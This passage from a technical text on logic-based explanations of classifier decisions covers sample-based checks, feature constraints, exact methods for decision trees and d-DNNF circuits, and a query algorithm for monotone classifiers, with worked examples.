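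On a sample, the comparison takes only polynomial time, O(*m*²*n*) for a test and O(*m*²*n*²) to find a reason, but it loses coherence. Cooper and Amgoud (2022), in *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, explain that the sample-based versions wrongly assume the sampled instances are the only possible ones. In their example, "milks its young" explains why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, and because it is a real animal, no correct constraint can exclude it. If the sample contains no platypus, both reasons pass the test. Constraints remove conflicts only at impossible inputs, so they leave the conflicts that matter most to users, which lie at possible inputs missing from the sample.

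Constraints could still help the methods that repair conflicts. The irrefutable explanation of the antelope included "no feathers" to rule out the reason for birds. With the constraint that no animal that gives milk has feathers, "gives milk" would rule out that reason on its own. Cooper and Amgoud leave coherent sample-based explainers with constraints to future work. One obstacle is that checking whether any possible instance satisfies two reasons is NP-hard for arbitrary constraints, though it is easy if each constraint links only two yes-or-no features.

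The constraints have to come from outside the black box, because it assigns a class to every input, even impossible ones. The 2022 slides list physical facts, dependencies known from databases, and regularities learned from data. Their examples include a safe constraint, "years of work are fewer than years of age", and an unsafe one, "California always votes Democratic". The state voted for the Republican presidential candidate in 1988. Data alone cannot show whether an unseen combination is impossible or just rare.

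If a true constraint is missing, reasons remain true but may contain extra values, and some apparent conflicts lie at inputs that will never occur. If a constraint is false, a reason can pass every test and still fail for a real input. For example, the rule "no animal that milks its young lays eggs" would make the reasons for the mouse and the eagle coherent by wrongly ruling out the platypus. Data entry errors can have the same effect. If a form describes an unmarried husband, the model still returns a decision, but reasons that depend on husbands being married don't guarantee what that decision will be.

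### Models that allow exact reasons

For some types of model, an algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason over the whole feature space in polynomial time. This removes the need for a sample, and the explanations cannot conflict. Decision trees, which the surrogate explainer relies on, are one such type. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning (2022)* adds decision graphs and naive Bayes classifiers. The latter are simple probabilistic models for which an algorithm can find even a smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time.

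*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) extends this to certain logical circuits, which combine yes-or-no features through "and" and "or" gates. In one broad class, d-DNNF, the inputs of an "and" gate never share a feature, and no two inputs of an "or" gate can be true together. These restrictions make it easy to check whether a circuit always returns 1 or always returns 0 once some features have fixed values. The usual deletion procedure can therefore test each shorter reason against every combination of feature values without listing them all.

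The example classifier is equivalent to "the fourth feature is 1, and so is the second or the third". For the instance (0, 0, 0, 0), deleting values from first to last leaves the explanation "fourth feature = 0", while deleting them from last to first leaves "second and third features = 0". Both explanations are correct. A neural network doesn't come as a circuit of this kind, and translating a classifier into one can take exponential time and space.

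Explaining a decision by a monotone classifier, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, doesn't require access to the model's structure. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds a minimal sufficient reason with two queries per feature. The algorithm starts with two copies of the explained instance. To test whether it can drop a feature, it sets that feature to its lowest value in one copy and its highest in the other. If both copies still get the same class, every instance in between does too, so the algorithm drops the feature. Otherwise it restores the original value in both.

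In their example, a student scores 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and 0 on an optional project. The final score is the higher of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A final score of at least 9 earns an A.

| Feature tested | Grade with its lowest value | Grade with its highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | keep |
| Exam | E | A | keep |
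| Homework | A | A | drop |
| Project | A | A | drop |

Eight queries therefore prove that scoring 10 on both the quiz and the exam guarantees an A, whatever the other marks are. With thirty features, sixty queries are enough.

The proof depends on knowing that the classifier is monotone. One pair of queries can disprove this, but confirming it for a black box usually requires information about how its developers built it. If the classifier isn't monotone, the algorithm can return a wrong explanation. Suppose a model recommends hiking only in mild weather, and the algorithm has to explain why the model advises against hiking on a freezing day. Because the model advises against hiking at both temperature extremes, the algorithm drops temperature and returns an empty explanation, even though mild weather would have changed the decision.
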